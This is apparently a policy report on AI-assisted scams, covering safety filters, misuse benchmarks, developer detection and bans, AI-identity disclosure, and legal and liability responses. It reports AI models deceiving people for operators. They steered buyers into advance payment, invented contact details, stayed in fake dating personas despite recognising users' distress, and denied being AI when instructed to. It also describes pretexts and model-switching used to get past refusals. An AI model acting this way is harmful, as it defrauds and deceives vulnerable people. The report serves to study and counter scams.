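| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Filters flagged 18.8 per cent of the romance-baiting dialogues, but every flag was a mistake. One filter classed an innocent message, which said "I'm rooting for your awkwardness", as harassment. The length of the dialogues helps to explain the figure. Over 210 to 350 messages, a filter that wrongly flagged between one message in 1,000 and one in 1,700 would flag about that share of dialogues.

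Llama Guard 3 did well on tax scams because they contain threats and urgent demands. The other two filters look mainly for abusive language, so their failure on tax scams is unsurprising, and it is little evidence of how well the separate systems that OpenAI uses to investigate its own customers work. The romance-baiting dialogues stopped before anyone asked for money, because a senior colleague usually takes over at that point in a real scam. These filters are now old, and the percentages may not apply to their successors. But a better filter would still struggle if it checked each message separately, because most of the messages contain nothing objectionable.

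### What current models refuse

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute asked 14 models for help with romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of company bosses. Each test was a series of 12 prompts that moved from planning the fraud to expanding it. The models refused or gave only generic information in 88.5 per cent of cases.

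Models helped more when users gave an innocent pretext, such as preparing a talk on security, than when they stated a criminal purpose. Refusals could also be inconsistent. In one run a model refused a prompt because the sequence of requests suggested malicious intent, but in another run it answered the same prompt with technical details.

These results are reassuring about advice on how to commit fraud, but workers in scam compounds already have playbooks and mostly want a translation or the next reply. The models tested also date from 2024 and 2025.

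A newer test, Squire's *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), comes closer to that kind of work. Squire gave ten models the role of a seller offering free patio furniture on Facebook Marketplace, with instructions to discourage pickup and get the buyer to send a $70 delivery fee, or half of it, in advance. The instructions did not use the word "scam" or any trick to bypass the model's safeguards. The same model also played the buyer, with one of four personalities ranging from credulous to guarded. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations.

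| Model playing the seller | Buyer paid in advance | Seller refused or warned the buyer | Seller agreed to payment on delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 104 | 1 | 2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 102 | 0 | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 99 | 13 | 4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 92 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 90 | 0 | 29 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 89 | 0 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78 | 0 | 41 |
| Muse Spark Open | 58 | 55 | 1 |
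| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25 | 7 | 88 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0 | 120 | 0 |

Each model played 120 conversations, some of which ended with the buyer leaving or without an agreement. Grok was the only model that always refused. Opus rarely refused, but it usually protected the buyer by agreeing to payment on delivery. Counting only refusals would hide this difference between Opus and the more willing models.

Guarded buyers, who wanted some way to trace the seller, were much harder to persuade than the others. Kimi invented a phone number in 16 of its 30 conversations with them, and the buyer paid in all 16.

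In 133 conversations the seller recognised a possible scam in its reasoning or messages, and the buyer still paid. Sonnet, for instance, reasoned that the arrangement was legitimate because "I do intend to deliver". Squire argues that these models judged their own honesty when they should have considered the buyer's risk. However, the instructions never told the seller that the furniture did not exist or would not arrive, and an honest but pushy seller could have written most of those instructions. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how models handle a suspicious job than of whether they would knowingly defraud someone, although inventing a phone number is dishonest in either case.

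The payment rate does not predict how people would behave, because the buyers were models instructed to want the furniture. A delivery-fee scam is also much simpler than an investment-club scam, which must sustain a story for months. Squire works for F-Secure, which sells scam protection and benefits from concern about the problem. Even so, the result shows that a scammer with no technical skill can get several current models to conduct a suspicious sale.

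### Detection across conversations and accounts

A developer can detect more by comparing many conversations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps aimed at Americans. The studio advertised the service as fully human, but about three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas running on Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 personas that had talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in that time, an average of at most about 94 per person.

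The studio hired real people for tasks that Claude could not do, such as live video calls and following users on social media. It mixed their profiles with the fake ones. Another company's model suggested three replies for these workers to choose from. Users needed credits to match and exchange messages, and they bought more with in-app coins.

This case is stronger evidence of automated conversation than the suspected AI investment groups because Anthropic could see the requests to its model. However, it was not an investment scam, and Anthropic does not report how much money the studio made. A syndicate could use similar software to build trust before a human colleague introduced an investment.

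No single exchange revealed the fraud. The studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and Claude stayed in character in effectively every exchange that Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, including when users mentioned serious illness or acute distress, but continued anyway. The pattern was much clearer across the whole operation, in which thousands of personas followed the same sequence of conversational stages and were all instructed never to admit that they were automated.

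Other requests from the same network can also show that a translation is part of a scam. According to OpenAI, some operators at the Myanmar scam centre that used ChatGPT to assign desks and dormitory places also asked it about the criminal penalties for online scams. An investigator who found those questions alongside thousands of translated love messages would have good reason to look further.

Scammers can weaken this kind of detection by dividing the work among different companies' models. The dating-app studio used one company's model for conversation, another's for suggested replies and an image-editing model for profile pictures, so no developer saw everything. Some business services also keep no record of customers' text. In an unrelated biology case, Anthropic found that a platform had used such a service to hide what its users were asking. Scammers also try to hide well-known signs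 of AI writing, as when one Cambodian operation told ChatGPT to remove the long dashes from its messages.

No one has published a figure for how many scam conversations these methods catch. Gressel and colleagues have released their dialogues, so researchers could use them to test software that reads whole conversations. They would also need long, affectionate conversations between honest people, because otherwise software could score well simply by treating affection as evidence of fraud.

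### Bans, identity checks and stolen keys

Once a developer has identified a scam network, it can ban all the accounts it can connect to that network. This stops the scammers' current work on that service, but they may come back. OpenAI reports that large scam centres very often try to restart after a ban and change some of their behaviour to avoid detection. Anthropic banned the operator of the biology platform in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days and, within weeks, was using new consumer subscriptions under new identities.

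Scammers can invent a cover story for a ban. After WhatsApp removed one operation's investment groups, its operators generated messages blaming the removal on false reports from a competitor. Members who already trusted the supposed expert might have believed this explanation.

Identity checks make it more expensive for banned users to return. Anthropic can require identification when an account shows signs of unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans users who do not provide it. But scam compounds already buy other people's identities to open social media accounts, for $70 to $100 according to Gressel and colleagues. If an AI developer accepted the same documents, the cost would be trivial compared with a victim's loss of $20,000. A check that compares the document with a live image of the user would be harder to pass, although a syndicate could force one of its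 workers to take it.

Resellers create a bigger gap because a developer that checks a reseller's identity learns nothing about the scammer behind it. The dating-app studio, for example, reached Claude through Chinese businesses that sell access and rotate accounts. According to Anthropic, these businesses create thousands of accounts using false identities and stolen payment cards. Their traffic has recognisable patterns, however, so Anthropic often bans their accounts for abusing its service without having to prove a scam.

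Checks that apply only to API customers would miss the copy-and-paste routine in scam compounds, which mostly used ordinary consumer accounts.

Criminals can bypass identity checks by using stolen API keys. An API key works like a password that a program sends with each request, and the key's owner is billed for each one. Anyone who steals the key therefore appears to be a customer the developer has already accepted. In a hacking case, Anthropic found that criminals used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The operator of Patriot Bait probably used stolen keys too.

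A developer could look for signs that an API key has been stolen, such as sudden changes in where or when it is used, the language of the requests or the type of task. Misuse should be easy to notice if a bakery's key is suddenly used to write conspiracy posts in the middle of the night, but much harder to find if a few hundred romantic messages are mixed in with a large company's customer-service chats. Key owners can limit the damage without anyone reading the text by capping spending and making the key work only from their own servers.

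### Exchanging leads

WhatsApp can see that an account is contacting hundreds of strangers but can't read its messages. OpenAI can see drafts of those messages without knowing who receives them. The companies can connect the drafts to the account's activity by exchanging leads. The Poipet investigation began when WhatsApp gave OpenAI a lead, and OpenAI reports that both it and Meta have shared details that helped with further investigations.

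Anthropic's dating-app case shows how much an AI developer's lead can help other companies. A studio used Claude to build dating apps with a screen that appeared only while Apple or Google was reviewing them. During the review, the studio could also hide a browser that sent payments to outside processors. It changed names in each version's code so that the stores would not notice the similarities. Anthropic probably learned of these tricks because the studio had used Claude. Anthropic gave the details to Apple and Google and told the developers of the other models about those models' part in the operation.

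Leads can depend on luck, as when one of a Cambodian operation's bulk text messages reached an OpenAI investigator, who could then watch the scam from the target's side. The published cases are successes the companies chose to describe, so they do not show how many leads produced no result or how much money victims lost before a company acted. Regular figures on the time from a lead to a ban would make the exchanges easier to judge.

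### Making models admit that they are AI

Victims might escape if models always answered "Are you a bot?" truthfully. Gressel and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would do so under the instructions from their WhatsApp trial, which told the model to pose as a human. They asked each model five questions, 20 times each, and none of the 300 answers disclosed that the speaker was an AI.

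*RealityTest* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested 17 text models with questions that people had written in five languages. The models had a role to play but no instruction about whether to admit being AI. When asked directly, the least open model disclosed that it was AI in 8 per cent of answers, and the most open, Claude Haiku 4.5, did so in 92 per cent. GPT-4o disclosed it in 13 per cent of answers and the newer GPT-5.1 in 86 per cent.

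Newer models had become more open by default about being AI, but a scammer could still easily make them lie. The improvement largely disappeared when the researchers added a short instruction, "Never say you are AI." Disclosure by the best models fell to between 3 and 27 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6 went from nearly 90 per cent when given no role to less than 5 per cent. Any scammer running a chatbot would include such an instruction, as the dating-app studio did.

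Giving a model a professional role can make it less likely to disclose that it is AI, even without an instruction to hide this. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), 16 open-weight models acknowledged being AI in more than 99 per cent of answers under neutral instructions, but in 35.4 per cent of answers to the first question when they played financial advisers. The questions were about their knowledge and expertise, so failing to mention being AI was less serious than denying it. But a victim might well ask a supposed investment expert about their training.

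In the survey behind *RealityTest*, only 31 per cent of the responses to an ambiguous conversation were direct questions about whether the other party was an AI. People were less direct in dating scenarios, possibly because they feared offending a real person. The wording of a question affected the AI's answer more than the choice of model did.

Developers could train models to admit to being AI when someone sincerely asks, whatever the operator's instructions. This would help most when the model writes to the victim directly. It would do little when a worker copies and pastes the model's replies, because the worker would see the admission and delete it. Software could also delete the admission, or pass victims who become suspicious to a person. The dating-app studio already tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot.

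Developers can attach a signed record of how an image or video was made, or hide a watermark in it. A platform that detected either one could label a deepfake before running it as an advert. However, a screenshot removes the attached record, and a scammer using an open-weight generator can leave out the watermark. Honest advertisers use AI images too, so a mark alone would not identify a scam. A mark would be more useful on a supposed photograph of a passport, like those the Poipet network made with ChatGPT, because a genuine photograph should not carry an AI watermark. A short chat message has too few words to carry a reliable hidden mark, and translating or rewording the message could remove the mark.

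### Whether scammers would switch to other models

Sceptics argue that stricter rules at OpenAI or Anthropic would only send scammers elsewhere. Some operations are already prepared for this. The biology platform automatically sent more permissive models the prompts that Claude would refuse, and OpenAI increasingly sees malicious users combine models from several companies.

Open-weight models are the obvious alternative. In tests by Mai and colleagues, the two models that gave the most usable help were open-weight models modified to remove their safeguards. They produced material that was ready to use or better in 22.5 per cent of cases, compared with 5.6 per cent across all the models. The more helpful of the two, an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, is small enough to run on a good home computer.

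Price would not stop scammers from switching either. In the furniture test, DeepSeek, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM, all available as open-weight models, cost less than half a cent per payment obtained, according to Squire. Opus cost about 13 cents, partly because it obtained so few payments. These figures cover short conversations, and months of romance baiting would cost more. The cheap models were also among the most compliant.

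The strongest evidence that scam compounds can't easily switch models is that those in the Gressel interviews relied on ChatGPT, usually through a VPN, and avoided Chinese models for fear of surveillance. That fear makes sense for a service run from China, but a syndicate that ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers would not send its messages to the developer. The compounds may have used ChatGPT because it was good enough and easy to use, in which case a series of bans could lead them to switch.

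Scammers who switch to open-weight models may still be visible to hosting companies, which many customers use to avoid maintaining their own hardware. Squire reached all ten models through one such intermediary. Hosting companies could look for suspicious patterns and exchange leads, although some may compete by promising not to look. Only scammers who run the model themselves avoid hosting companies entirely, and they need equipment and someone to maintain it. Large syndicates already employ AI specialists, so stricter developers would probably cause more trouble for small scammers.

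Displacement would also make developers' figures misleading. If scammers left ChatGPT, OpenAI would detect fewer scams and have fewer leads to give WhatsApp, even if just as many people were losing money. A developer therefore has reason to watch a network long enough to identify its accounts on other platforms before banning it, but the scammers can reach more victims the longer it waits.

### The cost to honest users

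Translation is the hardest service to restrict fairly. Migrants, small exporters and couples who speak different languages send requests that resemble a scam worker's. If a model refused every translation that mentioned love and money, it would turn away a woman writing to her husband about the rent. Bans based on a VPN or an unusual location would also affect travellers and people who use a VPN for privacy. A developer that offered a warning or a chance to appeal before closing an account would harm fewer legitimate users, but it would also alert scammers that they had been noticed.

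Companion apps raise a different problem, because some people knowingly choose a chatbot that stays in character. A model that kept reminding them it was AI would spoil the experience, but requiring it to answer truthfully when someone sincerely asks whether it is AI would disrupt it much less. Developers will find it harder to distinguish a companion app that tells its customers about the AI from one like the Chinese studio's, since both may send the model the same instructions. They could tell the two apart by checking how each app is advertised, without reading users' conversations.

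Detection across whole conversations also intrudes on privacy, because a developer has to keep and analyse intimate messages, including those of victims who do not know that an AI company is receiving them. In the exchanges Anthropic sampled, some people had disclosed an illness to someone they may have thought was a potential partner. Developers can reduce the intrusion by having software look for linked accounts first and letting investigators read messages only when there are other grounds for suspicion.

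Opus's behaviour in the furniture test suggests a response with fewer drawbacks in some cases. It usually offered delivery with payment on arrival, which an honest seller could accept but a scammer could not profit from. A model advising an investment club could similarly insist on a licensed broker and refuse to promise returns. This works only when the model has some freedom over what it writes. A model translating messages has to reproduce the original.

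### Asking a chatbot about a suspected scam

OpenAI has evidence that people use ChatGPT to identify and avoid scams millions of times a month. It estimates that this happens "up to three times" as often as people use ChatGPT for scams, but it does not explain how it made the estimate or specify whether it compared people, conversations or requests. It also cannot count scammers it has not detected, and many of their requests look like ordinary translation. If it missed many scammers, the true ratio of scam avoidance to scam use would be lower.

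If people checked for scams two million times a month, and there were at most three checks for every scam use, the estimate also implies roughly 670,000 or more scam uses a month. This assumes that OpenAI counted both in the same way.

OpenAI's better evidence comes from individual cases. For every scam operation in its October 2025 report, OpenAI had seen ChatGPT correctly identify the scam for someone and suggest safety measures. But OpenAI chose the examples, and it does not report how often ChatGPT wrongly reassured people or how many people kept their money after it warned them. One screenshot shows an investigator checking a text message from a fake TikTok recruiter, a scam that is much easier to recognise than a romance scam that develops slowly.

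Unlike any company in this section, potential victims have the whole conversation, including the request for money, and can choose to show it to a chatbot. A chatbot that saw only a greeting would have no more to work with than a filter, but a scam should be much easier to recognise when the victim describes the whole relationship, from the wrong-number text to the withdrawal fee. Many victims will not ask a chatbot, however, because they trust the scammer or have promised to keep the investment secret. Those who do ask may get a bad answer if the chatbot relies on the fake reviews that scammers publish for it to find.

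An independent test could show a chatbot the same scam conversation as it stood after one day, after one month and after the first request for money, mixed with honest conversations of the same length. The test should measure how often the chatbot reassures users about scams as well as how often it flags honest conversations, because a victim who is told that an investment looks safe may send more money.

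Developers train AI agents to distrust messages that try to change their instructions, since attackers use such messages to take control of them. This creates a further problem for people who let an agent deal with sellers for them, because a genuine warning can look like an attack. In 35 of the furniture conversations, the buyer played by Meta's Muse considered whether a safety warning from the seller was such an attack, according to Squire. One of these buyers decided to ignore the warning and paid after the seller returned to the sales pitch.

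## What prosecutions and liability rules have achieved

The SEC has won several cases against fake advisers and trading platforms because nobody came to court to defend them. Most of the defendants were companies that existed only on paper, so these victories have probably returned little money to victims. Prosecutors have done better where they found assets to seize. Australia and Singapore are now imposing duties on the banks and platforms that scammers use, but most of these do not begin until 2027.

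### What the SEC's suits have recovered

The Morocoin suit still appears to be pending, with no reported recovery almost a year after the SEC filed it. The SEC wants the three trading platforms to give up what they took, with interest, and is also seeking penalties. Before the SEC sued, Washington State had dissolved AI Wealth and Lane Wealth in May 2025 and Cirkor that October, and Colorado had listed the other four companies as delinquent.

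In April 2026, a court ordered AI Investment Education Foundation, one of the seven companies, to pay a $1,182,254 penalty over its false adviser form, according to the SEC. The case did not address the money that club members lost. Two days later, Washington State DFI (2026), the state's financial regulator, announced charges against Zenith and other "education foundations" over scams that allegedly took nearly $9.9 million. The SEC's $14 million may include some of those losses.

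In the NanoBit case, the SEC won a default judgment ordering four companies and two people to pay about $5.5 million in total. That is more than the roughly $2 million the scammers allegedly wired to Hong Kong, but about $4.8 million of it is penalties and only $598,000 is disgorgement, meaning gains the defendants must give up. The two individuals were ordered to disgorge only $60,603 and $4,500, so the court did not trace much of the money to them. The SEC did not report collecting any of these sums.

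The SEC has continued to file similar suits. In September 2026 it sued Cryptoaiml and TSAI Pro, two platforms that promised trading by AI, according to Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026). Supposed advisers in WhatsApp groups offered AI-generated stock tips for Cryptoaiml, while TSAI Pro rented out AI trading bots. The SEC alleges that neither platform did any trading. *Fake Crypto Trading Platforms Took $37 Million Through Group Chats, SEC Says* (Stone, 2026) reports that in November the SEC sued eight companies that allegedly worked in four pairs, each with a fake adviser and a fake crypto platform.

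| Case | Alleged takings | State in late 2026 | Money recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocoin and six other companies | At least $14 million | Apparently pending | None reported |
| NanoBit | More than $2 million, plus cryptocurrency | Default judgment in June 2026 | None reported, though the court ordered about $5.5 million |
| Cryptoaiml | $12.5 million | Sued in September 2026 | None reported |
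| TSAI Pro | More than $2.5 million | Sued in September 2026 | None reported |
| Eight companies registered in Colorado | More than $37 million | Sued in November 2026 | None reported |
| China Liberal share scheme, a criminal case | More than $200 million traced | Compensation process announced | More than $200 million forfeited |

The SEC's suits over Morocoin, Cryptoaiml, TSAI Pro and the eight Colorado companies cover about $66 million in total. People reported losing $8.6 billion to investment fraud in 2025, according to the FBI, so even full recovery in all of these suits would amount to less than 1 per cent of that sum.

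### Why civil suits often reach only shell companies

Someone overseas can cheaply set up an American company to look legitimate. One person in Beijing paid to register AI Wealth, Lane Wealth and Zenith, according to the SEC, and the platforms' internet accounts belonged to people in China and Malaysia. These are useful leads, but the person in Beijing could have been an agent who registers companies for customers. The SEC cannot arrest anyone and often needs help from foreign authorities to get records. It can sue the company much sooner because the company's name is on the website and registration papers.

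Suing a company like this may achieve little, however, because a company with no office, staff or money in the bank can ignore a court order. Nicholson reports in *SEC Wins $1.18M Default Judgment Over Fabricated Form ADV Disclosures* that AI Financial Education Foundation, another supposed adviser, had until 10 December 2025 to answer the SEC's complaint and never did. In June 2026 the court ordered it to pay $1,182,254, the same sum as the similarly named foundation in the Morocoin case.

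Delay makes recovery harder. AI Wealth and Lane Wealth stopped running their WhatsApp groups in June 2024, 18 months before the SEC sued them, and the money had already gone overseas. The November 2026 suit came only about six months after the alleged scheme ended, but scammers can move cryptocurrency abroad in minutes.

These suits can still make the next scam harder to run. According to *SEC Fake Advisors* (2026), a summary on a securities lawyers' website, the SEC sued 38 supposed advisers over false forms in August 2026 and removed their filings from its website. Victims who looked up one of these firms would no longer find an official-looking document. However, the SEC could have caught many of the forms with simple checks before publishing them, which would have cost far less than 38 lawsuits. Some forms listed offices where the firm had no presence, phone numbers that did not work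 or auditors that appeared in no public registry, and many contained nearly identical financial figures.

The SEC also has to show that a crypto scam falls under securities law. It now takes a narrower view of its power over cryptocurrency than it used to, but promises to keep pursuing fraud. The law firm McGuireWoods thinks the Morocoin case shows a tension between these positions. In its complaint, the SEC argues that the victims bought an "investment contract" because they put money into a common enterprise and expected profits from other people's work. On this theory, the scammers offered a security even though NeuralNet and its tokens never existed. A default judgment would leave this argument largely untested, since nobody would argue the other side.

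### Criminal charges, seizures and sanctions

Prosecutors have sometimes charged the people behind the companies. In the $211 million ramp-and-dump case, American prosecutors charged Guanhua Su, who allegedly helped create AI Investment Education Foundation. The SEC's civil case against the foundation produced only a penalty against the company. But an indictment alone does not recover any money, and a defendant abroad may never stand trial.

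The largest seizure concerns a Cambodian conglomerate, Prince Group. In October 2025 American prosecutors charged its chairman, Chen Zhi, with conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering. They alleged that the group ran compounds where trafficked workers carried out romance baiting, and they asked a court to forfeit about 127,000 bitcoin, then worth some $15 billion. The group denied wrongdoing. The government already controlled the coins, so it was in a far stronger position than the SEC was with its judgment against NanoBit. But a forfeiture court must resolve rival claims before victims can receive anything, and victims must connect their losses to the assets.

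The Prince case shows how much a syndicate can automate without a language model. Prosecutors described two rooms with 1,250 phones that controlled about 76,000 social media accounts. Their case is based on forced labour, fraud and laundering, and they do not have to prove that AI wrote any of the messages.

The United States and Britain imposed sanctions on Prince Group on the day of the charges. Sanctions freeze property within a government's jurisdiction and forbid its citizens and companies to deal with the target, so they can disrupt a syndicate whose leaders cannot be arrested. They do not transfer the frozen property to victims. In January 2026 Cambodia arrested Chen and sent him to China. His transfer makes an American trial unlikely but does not end the forfeiture case.

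Asian and Australian authorities have used very different powers. China executed 11 people in January 2026 over a family-run criminal organisation in Myanmar whose crimes included fraud and killings. Hong Kong police arrested the 27 suspects in the face-swapping case at their workplace. In 2025 an Australian court wound up 95 companies at the request of the financial regulator, ASIC, which suspected them of links to romance baiting and other scams. A liquidator can then look for the companies' assets, but as with the SEC's defendants, there may be none.

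The most prominent recent action in Europe is the European Commission's case against Meta over scam adverts. The case is still at a preliminary stage, and a fine would not repay victims.

### Whether using AI changes the offence, the proof or the penalty

Using AI makes little difference to the offence. The Morocoin complaint relies on long-standing bans on deception in the sale of securities, which apply whether a person or a program wrote the lie. Claims Journal reports that the SEC described Cryptoaiml and TSAI Pro as high-tech versions of old-fashioned scams. In all three cases, the scammers' claims about AI were part of the alleged deception. To prove those claims false, the SEC must show that the AI signals or trading did not exist, but it need not find out how the scammers wrote their messages.

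AI can make fraud harder or easier to prove. A deepfaked face or a fluent translation hides clues to a scammer's identity. But the SEC must show that the defendants knew their claims were false or were reckless about it, and a scammer's prompts could be excellent evidence of that. A request to write dialogue for six imaginary investors is much better evidence of intent than the finished chat. Investigators would have to get the prompts from the developer and then connect the account to a person. If the scammer ran an open-weight model, investigators would probably have to seize the computer.

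A scammer might argue that a chatbot produced a false promise without being instructed to. That would be a weak defence in a case like Morocoin, where the token issuers did not exist. Anyone who set up a chatbot to sell those tokens would know the offer was false, even if the model generated the wording.

The SEC's recent penalties do not appear to depend on AI. Each NanoBit company must pay $1,182,251, which is $3 less than each of the two foundations with "AI" in their names, although the SEC's summary of the NanoBit case does not mention AI. The AI Fraud Deterrence Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in November 2025, would raise the maximum fines for fraud committed with AI. A higher maximum might matter to a defendant in custody, but it would make no difference to a dissolved company that never paid its existing penalty.

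### Duties on platforms in Australia and Singapore

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in 2025, requires banks, phone companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect, disrupt and report scams. The Australian Government's *Competition and Consumer (Scams Prevention Framework—Regulated Sectors) Designation 2026* brought messaging, search and social media services under it in May 2026. Gupta's *Banks, telcos and digital platforms are now legally accountable for scam prevention* (2026) says that platforms' duties took effect on 1 July, but ASIC's *Scams Prevention Framework* says that most duties begin on 31 March 2027. In *Countdown to the SPF*, the law firm Mallesons expected the remaining rules to be finalised in the second half of 2026.

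The draft codes would require platforms to do much of what Meta and Google now do voluntarily. According to the Australian Treasury's *Explanatory Statement* (2026), platforms would have to check every advert before it appeared and confirm that the advertiser held any licence the product required. This would apply even if the product did not exist, as with a fake fund. Platforms would also have to monitor adverts for false celebrity endorsements, which could include scanning for deepfakes.

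Under the draft, the Treasury also expects a company that owns several services to treat information held by one as held by all. If Facebook flagged a user's post as suspicious, Meta might have to investigate the same user's activity on its messaging services, provided that one account gave access to both. This would help against investment clubs, which often advertise on one Meta app and chat on another, although many people have separate Facebook and WhatsApp accounts.

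Singapore's rules are more specific about chat groups and channels. The Singapore Police Force's *Code of Practice for Online Messaging and Conferencing Services* (2026) requires a user's consent before an unknown account can add them to a group. At present WhatsApp only alerts users after someone outside their contacts has added them. Apps must also limit how many people can join a channel unless its creator has passed stronger identity checks. Such a limit could have restricted Patriot Bait, which had about 17,000 subscribers, but the code does not set a number.

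Singapore's code also covers accounts run by AI, because it requires apps to look for "inauthentic or bot-controlled accounts" used in scams. It applies to WhatsApp and Telegram, among others, and most of its requirements take effect by 31 January 2027, according to otp.sg's *Singapore Tightens Rules on Social Media Advertisers and Messaging Platforms*. Only licensed firms, or advertisers they authorise, may promote financial products to users in Singapore.

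In September 2026 Singapore's parliament passed a law against scams. The law makes it an offence to supply personal details for creating an online account that will be used for crime, or to buy or sell such an account (Sun, 2026, *Online account mules face jail under new anti-scam laws*). The offences target the trade in identities that lets scammers return after a ban. Platforms could face penalties of up to S$10 million for each failure to meet their duties, according to AsiaOne's *New anti-scam Bill empowers authorities to fine online service providers* (2026). The previous maximum fine for ignoring an order to correct failings was S$1 million, plus a daily charge.

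Singapore has the best evidence of an effect, though it concerns an earlier set of rules. Police say measures introduced in June 2024 helped reduce scam cases on the designated platforms by about 37 per cent between 2024 and 2025, according to otp.sg. Scams and cybercrime as a whole fell by almost a quarter in 2025. The larger fall on the regulated platforms is consistent with the rules having worked, but some scammers may have moved to other services, and banks and phone companies were also acting against scams. It is too early to see any effect from Australia's new duties. The country lost A$2.18 billion to scams of all kinds in 2025, according to Gupta.

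### Who repays the victim

Britain has gone furthest in making payment firms reimburse fraud victims. Since 7 October 2024, when someone is tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, the firms that sent and received the money have had to repay up to £85,000, splitting the cost equally. They can deduct up to £100 and refuse claims from customers who were grossly negligent, but neither exception applies to vulnerable customers. The payments regulator says firms returned nearly 90% of eligible losses in the early months.

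That figure leaves out payments the scheme does not cover, including cryptocurrency and transfers abroad. More than half of the losses the SEC traced in the Morocoin case were in cryptocurrency, so a similar reimbursement scheme in the United States would not have refunded many of those victims. The average loss of about $169,000 was also well above the British reimbursement limit.

An Australian government paper proposes automatic compensation for scam losses under A$3,000, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia scams prevention draft code and rules released* (2026). That might help someone who bought from a fake shop, but few investment club victims lose so little. People with larger losses could complain to the company, then to an independent complaints body, or go to court. The complaints body will handle complaints about banks, phone companies and platforms, which should help people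 whose scam began on Facebook and ended with a bank transfer.

Crypto exchanges are the biggest gap in this arrangement. DECA (2026), an industry body for digital assets, notes with approval that they are not a regulated sector of their own. A bank may therefore be held responsible for a transfer to an exchange, while the exchange has no equivalent duty when the customer sends the cryptocurrency on to a scammer.

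The European Union reached a provisional agreement on new payment rules in November 2025. The rules were not yet in effect in late 2026 and will apply only after a transition period. They would require payment firms to refund customers deceived by someone posing as their own bank, but would not cover most investment scams. A platform that knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it would have to reimburse the payment firm for these refunds.

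American law generally requires banks to refund payments a customer did not authorise, but not those a scammer persuaded the customer to make. Federal law broadly protects platforms from liability for what other people post, which may be why Rhode Island's suit focuses on how Meta itself designed and targeted adverts. The SCAM Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, would require platforms to verify advertisers.

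| Rules | Status in late 2026 | Messaging services | Adverts | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's Scams Prevention Framework | Law, with most duties from 31 March 2027 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Singapore's codes of practice | Issued, with most duties due by 31 January 2027 | Yes | Yes | No |
| British reimbursement | In force since October 2024 | No | No | No |
| EU payment rules | Agreed provisionally in November 2025, not yet applied | Not the main target | Yes | No |
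| US SCAM Act | Bill | No | Yes | No |

None of these rules specifically requires AI developers to prevent scams or repay victims. A developer that also runs a social network would still have duties for the network, and a developer could be sued under general law.

### The case for platform liability and the objections to it

Supporters argue that the company best able to prevent a loss should have a financial reason to do so. This invented example shows how that could work. A platform earns $1 million from scam adverts that cost victims $20 million. If it has a one-in-ten chance of a $5 million fine, the expected cost is $500,000, and running the adverts still pays. If it had to repay a quarter of the losses to every victim who claimed, and 40 per cent of the losses led to claims, it would owe $2 million:

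$20 million × 0.25 × 0.40 = $2 million

A fine of more than $10 million would also make the adverts unprofitable at the same odds. Fines are simpler to impose because nobody has to prove which advert led to which loss. But with repayment, the cost to the platform rises automatically with the harm, and the victims receive the money.

Liability could also make companies block too many honest customers. If a bank or platform must pay for every scam it misses but not for customers it blocks by mistake, it has a reason to block whenever it is unsure. In Singapore, members of parliament worried that innocent people might have their bank accounts suspended, according to CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info* (2026). The government replied that people under restriction could still pay their daily expenses, according to AsiaOne's *Bank account holders restricted for suspected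 scam mule activities* (2026). Australia's draft would have banks and platforms assess the risks before they act and reverse the action if they were wrong. Compensation for people wrongly blocked would go further, because companies would then have to pay for both kinds of mistake.

How much a law puts pressure on encryption depends on how it defines platforms' duties. Australia's draft does not require messaging services to decrypt messages, according to the Australian Treasury. Services are expected to use metadata, device information and information users choose to share. Singapore's code requires apps to "proactively detect" suspected scams and does not mention encryption, although most of its specific measures use account information. A rule that made WhatsApp pay for every scam on its service would create a stronger incentive to inspect private messages than either, even if it never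 mentioned decryption. Lawmakers can reduce that incentive by making platforms liable only when they skip a required step, such as checking an advertiser's licence or acting on a report.

The remaining objection is that people will take less care if someone else bears the loss. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin also sees "honeypot" risks in Australia's reimbursement model, since easy compensation could attract fraud. This concern is reasonable for automatic payments for small losses, which a dishonest person could claim repeatedly, but less convincing for investment clubs. Few people would risk $169,000 because they might get some of it back after a long complaint, and most victims believe they are making money, so they have no reason to think about refunds.

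Carelessness is hard to judge after a long deception. The Australian Treasury lists ignoring scam warnings among the signs that a customer may be caught in a scam, but a bank could use the same behaviour to argue that the customer was negligent and should not get a refund. A bank that saw the customer override several warnings and sent the money without calling first also had a chance to prevent the loss. In the Treasury's example, a customer tries to send a large sum to someone she has met only online, and the bank holds the payment until it has spoken to her.
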